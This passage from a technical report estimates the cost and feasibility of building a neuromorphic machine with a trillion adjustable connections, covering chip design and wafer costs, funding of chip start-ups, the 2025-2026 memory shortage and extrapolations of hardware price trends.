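Biological neurons may also do more than artificial ones. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to reproduce its behaviour to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a single hidden layer was enough. These results make it hard to equate one synapse with one weight, although a brain may not rely on everything its neurons can do.

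Brains also learn continually, as their synapses change in response to nearby signals while they work. Developers normally train a language model and then keep its weights fixed while people use it. They can train it again later, but training only on new material tends to damage what the model learned before, so they usually mix in older examples. A model can use new information in its current text without changing any weights, but it loses that information when the text is gone.

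Whether a model's weights count as adjustable connections depends on what the machine is for. A GPU rack running a trillion-weight model meets the literal requirement for a trillion connections that can take many strengths, can be changed after manufacture, and are used at least as often as a brain uses its synapses. The rack isn't neuromorphic hardware, because its GPUs fetch the weights from separate memory and don't communicate by spikes. Running the model also doesn't show that the same rack would run a brain's sparse, constantly changing network equally well.

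### Wafer-scale processors

Wafer-scale processors keep the weights much closer to the circuits that use them. The WSE-3, which the American company Cerebras introduced in 2024, is a single piece of silicon measuring 46,225 square millimetres, about 54 times the area of the largest ordinary die. It has 900,000 small cores with 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread among them, plus spare cores to replace defective ones. The cores act when data arrive and can skip zeros, much as neuromorphic cores skip neurons that haven't fired.

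The WSE-3's memory is fast but small. Cerebras gives a total read speed of 21 petabytes a second, enough to read the whole memory about 480,000 times a second. Storing a trillion connection strengths would take 15 wafers at 5 bits each or 23 at 8 bits. At about 23 kilowatts per system, 23 of them would draw about 530 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as the GPU rack. The wafer count is higher than the two to five estimated for TSMC's densest SRAM because the WSE-3 uses an older process and much of its area goes to processing and communication circuits.

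Cerebras can also store the weights outside the wafer and send them in one layer at a time. One wafer can then train a model much larger than its memory, but its external connection carries only about 150 gigabytes a second. Sending a trillion 8-bit weights takes nearly 7 seconds, so the wafer could use each weight about 0.15 times a second, barely above the lowest rate in the specification.

A wafer-scale processor suits spiking networks better than these figures suggest, because neighbouring cores can exchange very small messages efficiently. That removes one of the main obstacles in supercomputer simulations. But a trillion connections would require either many wafers, with slower links between them, or a way to attach much denser memory.

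### Chips with the weights wired in

Some companies have taken the opposite approach and built the weights into the chip's wiring. In early 2026, the Canadian company Taalas presented such a chip, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights. At that density, a trillion weights would need about 125 chips.

The method resembles read-only memory. A factory prints a chip's metal wiring through masks, and the presence or absence of a small metal link can represent a bit. A few bits encode a weight. The chip doesn't need circuits to write these bits, and each weight can sit right beside the circuit that multiplies by it. This saves area and most of the energy of fetching weights, so the chip can be very fast and efficient.

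But the weights become permanent when the factory prints the metal. To change even one, the company has to order at least one new mask and manufacture new chips. Although the connections differ in strength, none can be adjusted, so a trillion of them would not meet the specification.

Taalas includes some ordinary memory for small adjustments to the model. A common way to make these adjustments is to keep a large table of weights fixed and add the product of two narrow tables to it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the chip would hold 16.8 million fixed weights. Two adjustable tables of 4,096 by 16 would add 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Changing them can alter the effective strength of all 16.8 million connections, but only in combinations that the small tables allow. That part of the model would therefore have 131,072 independently adjustable strengths, and a trillion-weight version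 built in the same proportion would have about 8 billion.

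## What development and construction cost today

Anyone who builds a trillion-connection machine pays two bills. The first is the fixed development cost, which covers design, verification (checking the design before manufacture), software and the masks that print the chip. The builder pays it once, however many machines follow. The second bill comes again with every machine:

cost per machine = fixed cost ÷ number built + wafers + packaging + memory + power + assembly

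For a single machine, the first term is nearly the whole price.

### Designing a chip

Most published design costs come from one consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). In 2018 it put the cost of designing a 28-nanometre chip at $51 million and a 5-nanometre chip at $542 million, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Its later estimate for a 2-nanometre chip is $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. VBsemi (2022), a component supplier, repeats similar figures that executives of the chip company Marvell showed to analysts.

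| Process | IBS | Marvell's series |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $51 million | $43 million |
| 16/14 nm | $106 million | – |
| 7 nm | about $300 million | $249 million |
| 5 nm | $542 million | $449 million |
| 3 nm | – | $581 million |
| 2 nm | $725 million | $724 million |

The two columns differ by only $1 million at 2 nanometres, so Marvell probably took its numbers from IBS, which would make the table one firm's view. In Marvell's series, the cost rises by 80% from 7 to 5 nanometres, then by 29% and 25% over the next two generations. Large designs can cost much more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer* gives a projection of about $1.5 billion for a complex 3-nanometre graphics processor, about 40% of it for software.

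The headline figures are probably too high. In 2014 IBS expected a 16/14-nanometre chip to cost about $310 million, but four years later it lowered its estimate to $106 million. Semiconductor Engineering applies a similar discount to the newer processes and gets about $280 million at 5 nanometres and $160 million at 7. It also points out that design teams reuse circuits, tools and software from earlier chips. Innovium, which made chips for network switches, built its first product with $150 million of funding. Even so, the article accepts the published figures as the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs.

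A neuromorphic chip should be cheaper to design than a phone processor of the same size, because it repeats one small core many times and engineers can verify that core once. This saving doesn't extend to software, because a new kind of machine has much less existing code to reuse.

### Masks, and why adjustable strengths save money

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of building a language model's weights permanently into silicon, as Taalas does. According to the paper, a mask set for a 5-nanometre chip has about 70 layers and costs around $30 million. With ordinary multiplier circuits, a model of 120 billion weights would cover 176,000 square millimetres, or more than 200 of the largest dies. Each die would hold different weights and need its own mask set, so the masks alone would cost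 over $6 billion.

Their design puts the weights in the wiring instead. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, so each artificial neuron gets 16 regions, one per value. A wire carries each input to the region for its weight, and the region adds up its inputs and multiplies the sum by that weight once. Only the upper layers of wire encode the weights, so 60 of the 70 mask layers can be the same on every chip. The model now fits on 16 chips. Separate mask sets for them would cost $480 million, and sharing the common layers cuts this to $65 million. Other development costs bring the fixed total to $184 million.

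Liu and colleagues estimate a cost of $462 million for a model with a trillion weights. Each change of weights adds to the cost, by an estimated $44.3 million for the smaller model. These figures come from a finished chip layout that nobody has manufactured, but Taalas has shown that the general method works. Taalas changes only two of roughly 100 layers for each model, and TSMC takes about two months to finish the chips, according to CNA's *Chip startup Taalas raises $169 million to help build AI chips*.

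A machine with adjustable strengths avoids most of this expense. All its chips can be identical, so one mask set serves a thousand chips or a million, and changing the strengths adds no manufacturing cost. However, each chip needs extra circuitry. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) puts the requirement at 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as a hardwired design, plus storage for the strengths, but that figure is for superconducting circuits, where the trade-off may differ. The penalty looks smaller in ordinary silicon. Liu and colleagues found that their hardwired circuits took 95% of the area of the SRAM that would hold the same weights, so an adjustable version would need that SRAM as well as arithmetic circuits.

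### Wafers

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, and reported prices conflict. TrendForce cites about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and over $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one, a rise of at least 50%. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a rise of only 10–20%. The reports differ mainly on the 3-nanometre price, which the second assumes is already $25,000 to $27,000, as PhoneArena explains. Both put the 2-nanometre price at about $30,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumoured $45,000 per wafer for the process after 2 nanometres. TSMC has also told customers that every process from 7 nanometres onward will cost more, so moving back one generation won't avoid a price rise, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*.

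Wafers on a 28-nanometre process cost far less, roughly $3,000 each. PhoneArena also reports that factories running 28-nanometre and older processes are underused, so a small customer should be able to get capacity there.

### One machine, a hundred and ten thousand

The formula can be applied to a cabinet of 1,000 identical chips, each handling a billion connections. Storing an 8-bit strength and a 30-bit target for each connection takes 4.75 gigabytes per chip, held in ordinary DRAM beside it. The specification requires each chip to process up to 10 billion events a second. TrueNorth processed 26 billion a second on about 430 square millimetres of 28-nanometre silicon, although its connections were much simpler and stored on the chip. An area of 500 square millimetres is therefore a plausible guess for a 28-nanometre chip, and 100 square millimetres should be enough at 5 nanometres, where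 circuits are six to ten times denser.

| Item | Assumption | 5 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, masks included | Semiconductor Engineering's discounted figure; IBS's figure | $280 million | $51 million |
| Wafers | 2 at $20,000; 15 at $3,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| Packaging and testing | $50 per chip | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Memory | 6 gigabytes per chip at $20 per gigabyte | $120,000 | $120,000 |
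| Electricity for three years | 10 kilowatts; 20 kilowatts | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Boards, power supplies, links, cooling, assembly | $300 per chip | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Each machine, without fixed cost | | $535,000 | $565,000 |

The wafer counts assume one defect per ten square centimetres, which leaves 90% of the small chips and 61% of the large ones working. The electricity price is the 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Liu and colleagues use. The 28-nanometre wafer price and all the figures for packaging, memory, power draw and boards are round guesses, and none of the totals includes a profit. Dividing the fixed cost among the machines gives:

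| Machines built | Cost of each, 5 nm | Cost of each, 28 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $280.5 million | $51.6 million |
| 100 | $3.3 million | $1.1 million |
| 10,000 | $563,000 | $570,000 |

The older process is cheaper up to about 7,600 machines. That break-even number depends almost entirely on the guessed power draw, so it could easily be several times higher or lower, but nobody has a plan to sell thousands of brain-scale machines. For a builder planning one machine or a hundred, the older process is the better choice unless it can't reach the required speed. Using IBS's full $542 million would raise the price of each 5-nanometre machine to about $6 million if 100 are built, but only to $589,000 if 10,000 are built.

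Wafers make up less than a tenth of the recurring cost, so even at $45,000 a wafer, the 5-nanometre machine would cost only $50,000 more. The number of chips affects the cost much more than the wafer price does. On Intel's Loihi 2, the irregular wiring of the fruit-fly brain cut the rate of events far below the chip's peak. If the same problem required this machine to use 10,000 chips, with the same total memory, each machine would cost between $4 million and $5 million, excluding any share of the fixed cost.

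An Nvidia rack of the kind described in the previous section sells for roughly $3 million to $4 million, and Nvidia has already spread the development cost over many thousands of racks. A laboratory that wants a single machine with a trillion connections would pay at least 13 times as much for a custom design at 28 nanometres. If a hundred machines were built, each would cost about a third as much as a rack. This comparison assumes that both systems can run a spiking network of that size in real time, which nobody has yet shown.

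### What public programmes have spent

Real projects have often cost less than these formulas suggest. SpiNNaker took about £15 million and more than ten years to build. The Manchester team kept costs down by using an old manufacturing process, licensed Arm processors and university staff. IBM developed TrueNorth under SyNAPSE, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA gave IBM about $53 million between 2008 and 2014, and spent more than $100 million on the whole programme, which also funded HRL Laboratories. These figures understate the full costs, since universities and companies also contribute salaries, buildings and earlier work.

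The Human Brain Project spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023, much of it from the European Union. Only part of this went to hardware, including work on SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. The rest paid for brain atlases, simulation software, medical data and work in several other fields. The €600 million is therefore a poor estimate of what a machine costs, although people sometimes quote it as one.

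No budget for DeepSouth appears to be public. Its designers used commercial FPGAs, which spared them the cost of masks and most of the cost of chip design. This is attractive for a single machine, but it makes construction more expensive.

### What investors have spent

The companies in the table below have raised about $1.8 billion in total, far more than any of these programmes spent. Unconventional AI, led by Naveen Rao, a former head of AI at Intel, raised $475 million at a $4.5 billion valuation in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI*, 2025). Temkin's *Unconventional AI confirms its massive $475M seed round* (2025) describes this as the first instalment of a round that could reach $1 billion. No second instalment had appeared by October 2026, when EconoTimes' *Etched, Unconventional AI and Legora Disclose $2.075 Billion in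 Funding* listed only the original sum.

Unconventional wants to build AI chips that use a thousandth of the energy of current ones, with analogue circuits inspired by biology. It needs many of the same parts as a trillion-connection brain, though it isn't trying to build one. Rao told Reuters that the company had expected three years of research and five years to a product. It has already finished its first test chip and nearly finished a second, which he credits to AI tools, according to CNA's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. A test chip is still a long way from a product, and the company bought NeuReality for about 40 engineers who had turned chips into products before. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality* gives market estimates of $150 million to $200 million for the purchase. If those are right,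 hiring an experienced team cost three to four times as much as IBS allows for a whole 28-nanometre design, although Unconventional paid partly in its own shares.

| Company | Raised | What the money had produced |
|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI | $475 million | one test chip, a second nearly finished |
| Taalas | $219 million by February 2026 | a working chip with fixed weights |
| NeuReality | $105 million in total | several AI chips |
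| Normal Computing | $50 million in its 2026 round | had a prototype design ready for manufacture |
| Etched | $1 billion in July and August 2026 | a first rack in a customer's hands |

Normal Computing's chips use the randomness of physical systems to calculate, according to Fortune (2026). The table mixes total funding with single rounds, so it shows how much investors will risk at different stages, not what each chip cost.

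### Companies that ran short

Mythic, an American company whose chips multiply inside flash memory, had raised about $160 million when it ran out of money in November 2022. It already had working chips, but sales hadn't come in time. Investors restarted it with $13 million in March 2023, and it raised another $125 million in December 2025. Its technology survived, which suggests that investors doubted the timing and the market more than whether the chips would work.

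Rain AI's work was more closely related to brain-scale hardware. The company began with memristors on randomly laid nanowires, much like the self-assembling networks described earlier, and later moved to digital in-memory computing. In 2025 it was reportedly looking for a buyer after a planned $150 million funding round fell through. NeuReality found a buyer, but according to Globes, the estimated sale price was below its 2023 valuation of $220 million.

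Taalas fared better. AMD agreed to buy it in August 2026 for an undisclosed sum. The companies expect to complete the deal in the fourth quarter, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). Taalas designed its chip for one popular language model, so its purpose was immediately clear to customers. However, the speed figures come from Taalas itself, and independent tests had not appeared a few weeks after the launch, as AI Central's *Hardwired* points out.

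### Who can't build one, and why

A university group can make small neuromorphic chips for perhaps $100,000, because several customers can share a mask set and each receive a few dozen samples. A full 28-nanometre design costs $51 million, which is more than almost any single research grant would cover, and the group would also need programmers for years afterwards. SpiNNaker shows that a patient team can achieve a surprising amount with less money, but only with ordinary digital circuits.

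For a start-up, $51 million is now a fairly normal sum to raise. Companies that provide chip-design services are growing too. *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding* (Shilov, 2026) describes TYLsemi, which aims to supply custom chips to small companies that can't invest billions. The difficulty is surviving the years between the first test chip and the first large order, which is when Mythic ran out of cash. A company that sold a hundred of the 28-nanometre machines would need to charge $1.1 million each to break even, and would have to find a hundred buyers who preferred its machine to a rack of GPUs.

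A national programme could afford both development and construction. A 28-nanometre design and a hundred machines would cost about $108 million, well under a fifth of the Human Brain Project's budget. The obstacle is a lack of agreement on what to build. In September 2024, the US Department of Energy held a workshop to set priorities for neuromorphic research. Dickman (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing*, reports that participants were still asking whether to start with an insect's brain or a mouse's, and which devices future machines would use. Committing that much money to one design before settling those questions would be a large risk for a public funder.

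A large technology company faces no serious financial obstacle. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. At that rate:

| Project | Cost | Share of $725 billion | Time the four firms take to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-nanometre design | $51 million | 0.007% | 37 minutes |
| 5-nanometre design | $280 million | 0.04% | 3.4 hours |
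| 10,000 machines, 5 nm, with design | $5.6 billion | 0.8% | 3 days |

The comparison shows only that these companies could afford the sum. They expect data centres to earn back their cost, whereas a brain-scale spiking machine has no customers waiting. Its engineers and factory capacity would also have to come from projects that have customers.

### Whether the missing piece is a use

Some people conclude that money is no longer the barrier, and that companies would pay for a trillion-connection neuromorphic machine now if someone showed what it was good for. The funding record mostly supports them. Investors gave Unconventional $475 million before it had a chip. Etched raised $700 million in August 2026, a month after it delivered its first rack, with customer contracts already worth over $1 billion. Most of the networks researchers run on two existing neuromorphic machines, Hala Point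 and Darwin Monkey, are also far smaller than the machines can hold. If price were keeping users away, researchers would presumably have filled these machines by now.

The low estimates apply only to standard processes. A designer who needs dense memristors, or any other device that foundries don't offer, must also pay to develop the manufacturing process. TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux* estimates that developing a new leading-edge process will soon cost $8 billion to $10 billion, and that this cost has grown by nearly 30% with each generation. Tom's Hardware cites an IBS estimate of $28 billion for a 2-nanometre factory. Adding a layer of new devices to an existing process would cost far less than either, but the foundry would have to agree, and it has little reason to disrupt a production line for a customer who wants a few dozen wafers.

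Dickman quotes Jeff Shainline, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who expects neuromorphic systems to grow quickly once a commercial foundry can run the full process. His group hopes to fit as many neurons as the human cortex has into a two-metre box. Shainline has an interest in such a project, and he doesn't address the wiring and programming of a large machine. But he is surely right that laboratories can't produce enough devices. The sum is therefore still a barrier to machines built from new devices, at least until a foundry adopts those devices for some other product.

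Software is the other continuing expense, for digital machines as well. IBS attributes about 40% of design costs to software, assuming an industry with compilers, libraries and trained programmers. Taalas largely avoided this expense because its chip runs one fixed model, and only one of its engineers works on software, part-time. A machine whose connections change as it runs can't avoid it that way. Someone has to write tools that place a network on thousands of chips, route its spikes and show users why it learned the wrong thing.

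The claim is roughly right for a digital machine with DRAM but wrong for one that depends on new devices. Even for the digital machine, cost is hard to separate from use, because the number of buyers sets the price. The 28-nanometre machine costs $51.6 million with one buyer and $1.1 million with a hundred. Most researchers who might discover a use for it would need the lower price, which they can't get until enough other people already want the machine.

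## How falling and rising hardware prices change the estimate

Anyone who can't afford a machine today can wait for hardware to get cheaper. If costs halve at regular intervals, the wait is

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(cost now ÷ affordable cost)

The doubling time is the number of years before the same money buys twice as much. The logarithm is the number of times the cost has to halve, which is three for an eightfold fall (2 × 2 × 2 = 8) and about ten for a thousandfold fall.

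Excluding design, the 28-nanometre cabinet costs about $565,000. If that price fell a thousandfold, the cabinet would cost as much as a basic laptop. A builder could instead wait until $565,000 buys 10¹⁴ connections, the low estimate for a human brain, rather than 10¹². That would take a hundredfold increase in connections per dollar, or 6.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait for a thousandfold price fall | Wait for 10¹⁴ connections at the cost of 10¹² |
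|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 13 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 20 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 33 years |

An error in the starting cost matters much less than an error in the doubling time. If the cabinet costs twice the estimate, the date comes one doubling time later. But if the doubling time is five years instead of two, the thousandfold fall takes 30 years longer.

The last column is optimistic because it assumes a machine with a hundred times as many connections costs only a hundred times as much. If cost grew with the 3/2 power of size, as Katti and colleagues estimate for energy in stacked designs, the larger machine would cost a thousand times as much, and the waits would again be 20, 30 and 50 years.

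### How fast the parts have improved

The parts of such a machine have improved at very different speeds, and several have slowed down.

| Quantity | Change | Time to improve twofold |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM cell area, TSMC | 0.070 to 0.027 square micrometres, 2015 to 2018 | about 2 years |
| SRAM cell area, TSMC | 0.021 square micrometres in both 2020 and 2025 | no improvement |
| DRAM price per bit, about 1970 to 2010 | tenfold fall every 5 years | 1.5 years |
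| DRAM price per bit, 2010s | at a rate of tenfold in 14 years | about 4 years |
| Flash price per bit, 2010 to 2020 | roughly $2 to $0.10 per gigabyte | about 2.3 years |
| GPU arithmetic per dollar, 2006 to 2021 | steady growth | about 2.5 years |
| GPU memory speed per dollar, 2020 to 2025 | 1.6 to 2.1 times | 5 to 7 years |
| Operations per unit of energy, long-run trend | steady growth | 1.6 years |
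| Most efficient supercomputer, 2022 to 2026 | 63 to 73 billion operations a second per watt | about 18 years |
| Connections in the largest neuromorphic machine, 2020 to 2024 | 100 to 128 billion | about 11 years |

SRAM is the clearest case of a trend that has stopped. Its cell is the same size in TSMC's 2-nanometre process as in the 5-nanometre process five years earlier, so recent gains in density have come from the circuits around the cells. A 2-nanometre wafer costs much more than a 5-nanometre one did in 2020, so a bit of SRAM has probably become more expensive.

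The GPU memory figure comes from comparing the V100 in Carlsmith's estimate with an Nvidia GB300 rack at $3 million to $4 million. Per dollar, the rack does about five times as much arithmetic as the V100 but reads only about twice as much data per second. The rack's price also includes cables, cooling and ordinary processors, but this lowers both ratios slightly and by the same proportion, so it can't explain the gap between them. A spiking network spends most of its time fetching connection strengths, so the smaller improvement, in data read per second, is more relevant to it.

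Katti and colleagues describe how the energy used per operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a picojoule in recent AI chips. They expect the trend to flatten near 0.1 picojoules, a commonly cited floor for conventional circuits. By their figures, Nvidia's H100 already uses 0.18 picojoules, which leaves room for less than one more doubling of efficiency. The floor varies by type of operation, and arithmetic with fewer bits can use less energy.

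The supercomputer record is even less encouraging. NVIDIA puts the best efficiency in June 2026 at 73.3 billion operations a second per watt, only 17% above the best of June 2022. TOP500 lists LineShine, the fastest computer in the same ranking, at 52 billion. Both figures are for 64-bit arithmetic. Chipmakers have neglected it in favour of the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so the figures exaggerate the slowdown.

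The largest neuromorphic machines of 2024 and 2025 had similar numbers of connections, with 128 billion in Hala Point and at least 96 billion in Darwin Monkey. Extrapolating from earlier growth gives very different dates for reaching a trillion, depending on the starting point. Growth from Pohoiki Springs to Hala Point would reach a trillion in the late 2050s, while starting from the single TrueNorth chip of 2014, with 256 million connections, gives 2027. Neither date deserves much weight, because the number of connections depends mostly on how many chips a sponsor bought. The rated connections per chip fell from 256 million in TrueNorth to about 130 million in Pohoiki Springs and 111 million in Hala Point, partly because the later chips store more bits for each connection.

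For a machine that keeps its connection strengths in DRAM, a doubling time of four or five years fits the recent evidence best. Two years fits GPU arithmetic, which isn't the bottleneck. Between two and three years fits flash, but only for networks that seldom use each connection.

### The memory shortage

DRAM prices had been falling slowly, but they have risen since late 2025. AI data centres need more memory than factories can make, and manufacturers have moved production towards server memory and HBM. In October 2025, the market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM (excluding HBM) to rise by 18–23% that quarter, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). They actually rose by 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), and TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90–95% in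 the first quarter of 2026.

Later figures conflict. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reports TrendForce's July forecast of a 13–18% rise in the third quarter. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* gives rises of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, with about 20% expected in the fourth. The most recent fourth-quarter forecast is 10–15%, or 15–20% including HBM, according to udn's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

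| Quarter | Rise in DRAM contract prices |
|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | 45–50% |
| First of 2026 | 90–95% (forecast) |
| Second of 2026 | about 80% |
| Third of 2026 | 13–18% (forecast) or about 40% |
| Fourth of 2026 | 10–15% or about 20% (forecasts) |

Multiplying these rises gives a price at the end of 2026 that is six to nine times the price in the third quarter of 2025. The average price buyers paid has probably risen less. DRAM makers' revenue rose 4.7 times in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion, and some of that growth may have come from selling more memory. Revenue grew by 24.5% in the third quarter of 2026, which fits a 40% price rise only if shipments fell by about a tenth. A range of four to nine times covers both the multiplied price rises and the revenue growth. Flash prices rose too, by 33–38% in the fourth quarter of 2025, with a further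 rise of 15–20% forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) and *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

Most people in the industry expect the memory shortage to last until at least 2028. Samsung told investors that it would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would persist through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron has already committed most of its 2027 supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, expects the worst to continue until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). The chairman of SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on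 track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*).

All of these people sell memory, and customers who expect a long shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. Memory has also had repeated booms and gluts. Blocks and Files' *Memory semiconductor supercycle set to run through 2028* (2026) describes troughs in 2019–2020 and 2023, and cites a research institute that considers oversupply in 2028–2029 a realistic possibility if AI demand weakens as new factories open. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors also worry about oversupply.

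How much the shortage delays a cheaper machine depends on where prices settle afterwards. An eightfold rise, near the top of the range, cancels three halvings. For a machine whose whole cost is DRAM, the thousandfold fall from mid-2025 prices would then arrive on these dates:

| Doubling time | No shortage, or a glut that returns prices to the old trend | Prices return to the 2025 level at the end of 2028, then fall | Prices stay eight times higher, then fall from 2027 |
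|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2045 | 2049 | 2053 |
| 3 years | 2055 | 2059 | 2066 |
| 5 years | 2075 | 2079 | 2092 |

The waits for 10¹⁴ connections lengthen in the same way. If prices stay eight times higher, a builder with a mid-2025 budget has to wait 19, 29 or 48 years from 2027, instead of 13, 20 or 33.

A real machine is much less sensitive to memory prices, because memory is only part of its cost. The $20 per gigabyte assumed for the cabinet already reflects the shortage. At about $3, roughly the price in mid-2025, the cabinet's 6 terabytes would cost $18,000 instead of $120,000. The total would fall from $565,000 to $463,000, which is equivalent to 0.3 doublings, or seven to 18 months. The builder might still have trouble finding a supplier. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68%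 in 2027. According to udn, price caps in long-term contracts now cover nearly half of all purchases, but a laboratory buying a few terabytes is unlikely to have such a contract.

The shortage has also reduced the price advantage of a cabinet that uses ordinary DRAM. In the second quarter of 2025, the HBM in GPU racks cost more than four times as much as ordinary server memory, but TrendForce expected this gap to narrow considerably in 2026. GPU makers have difficulties too. Nvidia is reportedly considering memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip, which would let the same supply of DRAM equip 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory.

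### Whether the improvement will continue

Stacking is the best reason to expect further progress. A 48-layer flash chip from 2016 stored about 2.6 billion bits per square millimetre, and current chips with more than 300 layers store about 11 times as many, a doubling every three years. At that pace, it would take about five more years to reach the 100 billion bits that TechInsights projects for a thousand layers.

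New kinds of memory could bring a sudden improvement. Katti and colleagues argue that SRAM and DRAM have stagnated partly because each cell holds only one bit. Storing five bits in a cell of the same size would equal 2.3 doublings, or about seven years of progress at a doubling time of three years. But this gain would come only once, and they acknowledge that most of the new memories now on sale still hold one bit per cell.

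Volume production also lowers costs, in many industries by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. At that rate, the cost of a machine would fall tenfold after about ten doublings, at roughly the 1,300th machine, and a thousandfold after 31 doublings, at about two billion machines. A brain-scale machine can become cheap only by using parts that factories already make in huge numbers for phones, computers and data centres, because its own sales would be too small.

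Other trends have already stalled. Katti and colleagues note that processor clock speeds have stayed around 3 to 4 gigahertz for nearly two decades, and that the speed of a single processor core has been roughly flat since 2010, after rising almost a thousandfold from the late 1980s. Transistor counts are still climbing, from over 10 billion per processor in 2020 to a projected trillion in the early 2030s, but adding transistors no longer makes processors proportionally faster. This affects brain-like networks less than most programs because they divide naturally into many small tasks.

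Sales of large computers have also slowed. Only 27 systems were new to the November 2026 list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, the lowest number ever, according to TOP500 (2026). New machines may offer too little improvement to justify replacing old ones. Equally, AI companies may have bought the processors and memory that research centres wanted, in which case the slowdown reflects the shortage rather than a limit of the technology.

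Flash and other stacked memories have room for a few more doublings, but the thousandfold fall in price needs ten. Nobody has a detailed plan for the later ones, so the 20-year wait is a best case.

### Why cheaper hardware also helps the rivals

Lower hardware prices don't necessarily make a neuromorphic machine a better purchase relative to GPUs. GPUs use the same kinds of wafers and memory, so their prices can fall for the same reasons. If both become cheaper at the same rate, their relative price stays the same.

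It may even fall behind, because cheaper parts don't reduce the fixed development cost. Suppose a builder makes a hundred of the 28-nanometre machines, so that each carries $510,000 of that cost. If everything else halves in price every two years, and so does a $3.5 million GPU rack:

| Years from now | Neuromorphic machine | GPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.08 million | $3.5 million |
| 5 | $610,000 | $620,000 |
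| 10 | $530,000 | $110,000 |

The neuromorphic machine loses its price advantage after about five years. With a doubling time of five years, the advantage would last nearly 13 years. A builder could spread the development cost over more machines if more buyers appeared, but those buyers could also choose the cheaper rack.

Electricity costs, by contrast, favor the neuromorphic machine. At the electricity price assumed for the cabinet, a GPU rack uses about $350,000 of electricity in three years, compared with $50,000 for the neuromorphic machine. If racks get cheaper without using less power, electricity becomes most of their cost. Including electricity extends the neuromorphic machine's lead from five years to nearly eight. The $300,000 saved per machine would cover a $51 million design cost if the builder made about 170 machines.

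That saving depends on GPUs not becoming much more efficient. According to figures collected by Katti and colleagues, Intel's Loihi 2 performs about 15 trillion operations a second per watt, against 5.65 trillion for the H100. If GPU efficiency doubled every two and a half years, GPUs would match Loihi 2's current figure in three and a half years. The neuromorphic advantage should be larger on irregular spiking networks, but GPUs have far better software. Katti and colleagues think it unlikely that data centres will install neuromorphic chips alongside GPUs in the near future. They expect demand to come first from small devices such as drones and sensors, which need much less memory than a brain-scale machine.

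### Testing an old extrapolation

In 2015, the research project AI Impacts used a price trend to estimate when communication on the scale of a human brain would become affordable. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from Graph500, a benchmark in which a computer starts at one point in a huge random network and follows the links, or edges, outwards until it has reached every connected point. This search needs very little arithmetic, so the score mostly depends on how fast the computer can fetch scattered data and pass messages between its parts.

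AI Impacts treated each spike passing through a synapse as one traversed edge, which makes the unit equivalent to the synaptic event:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes a second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

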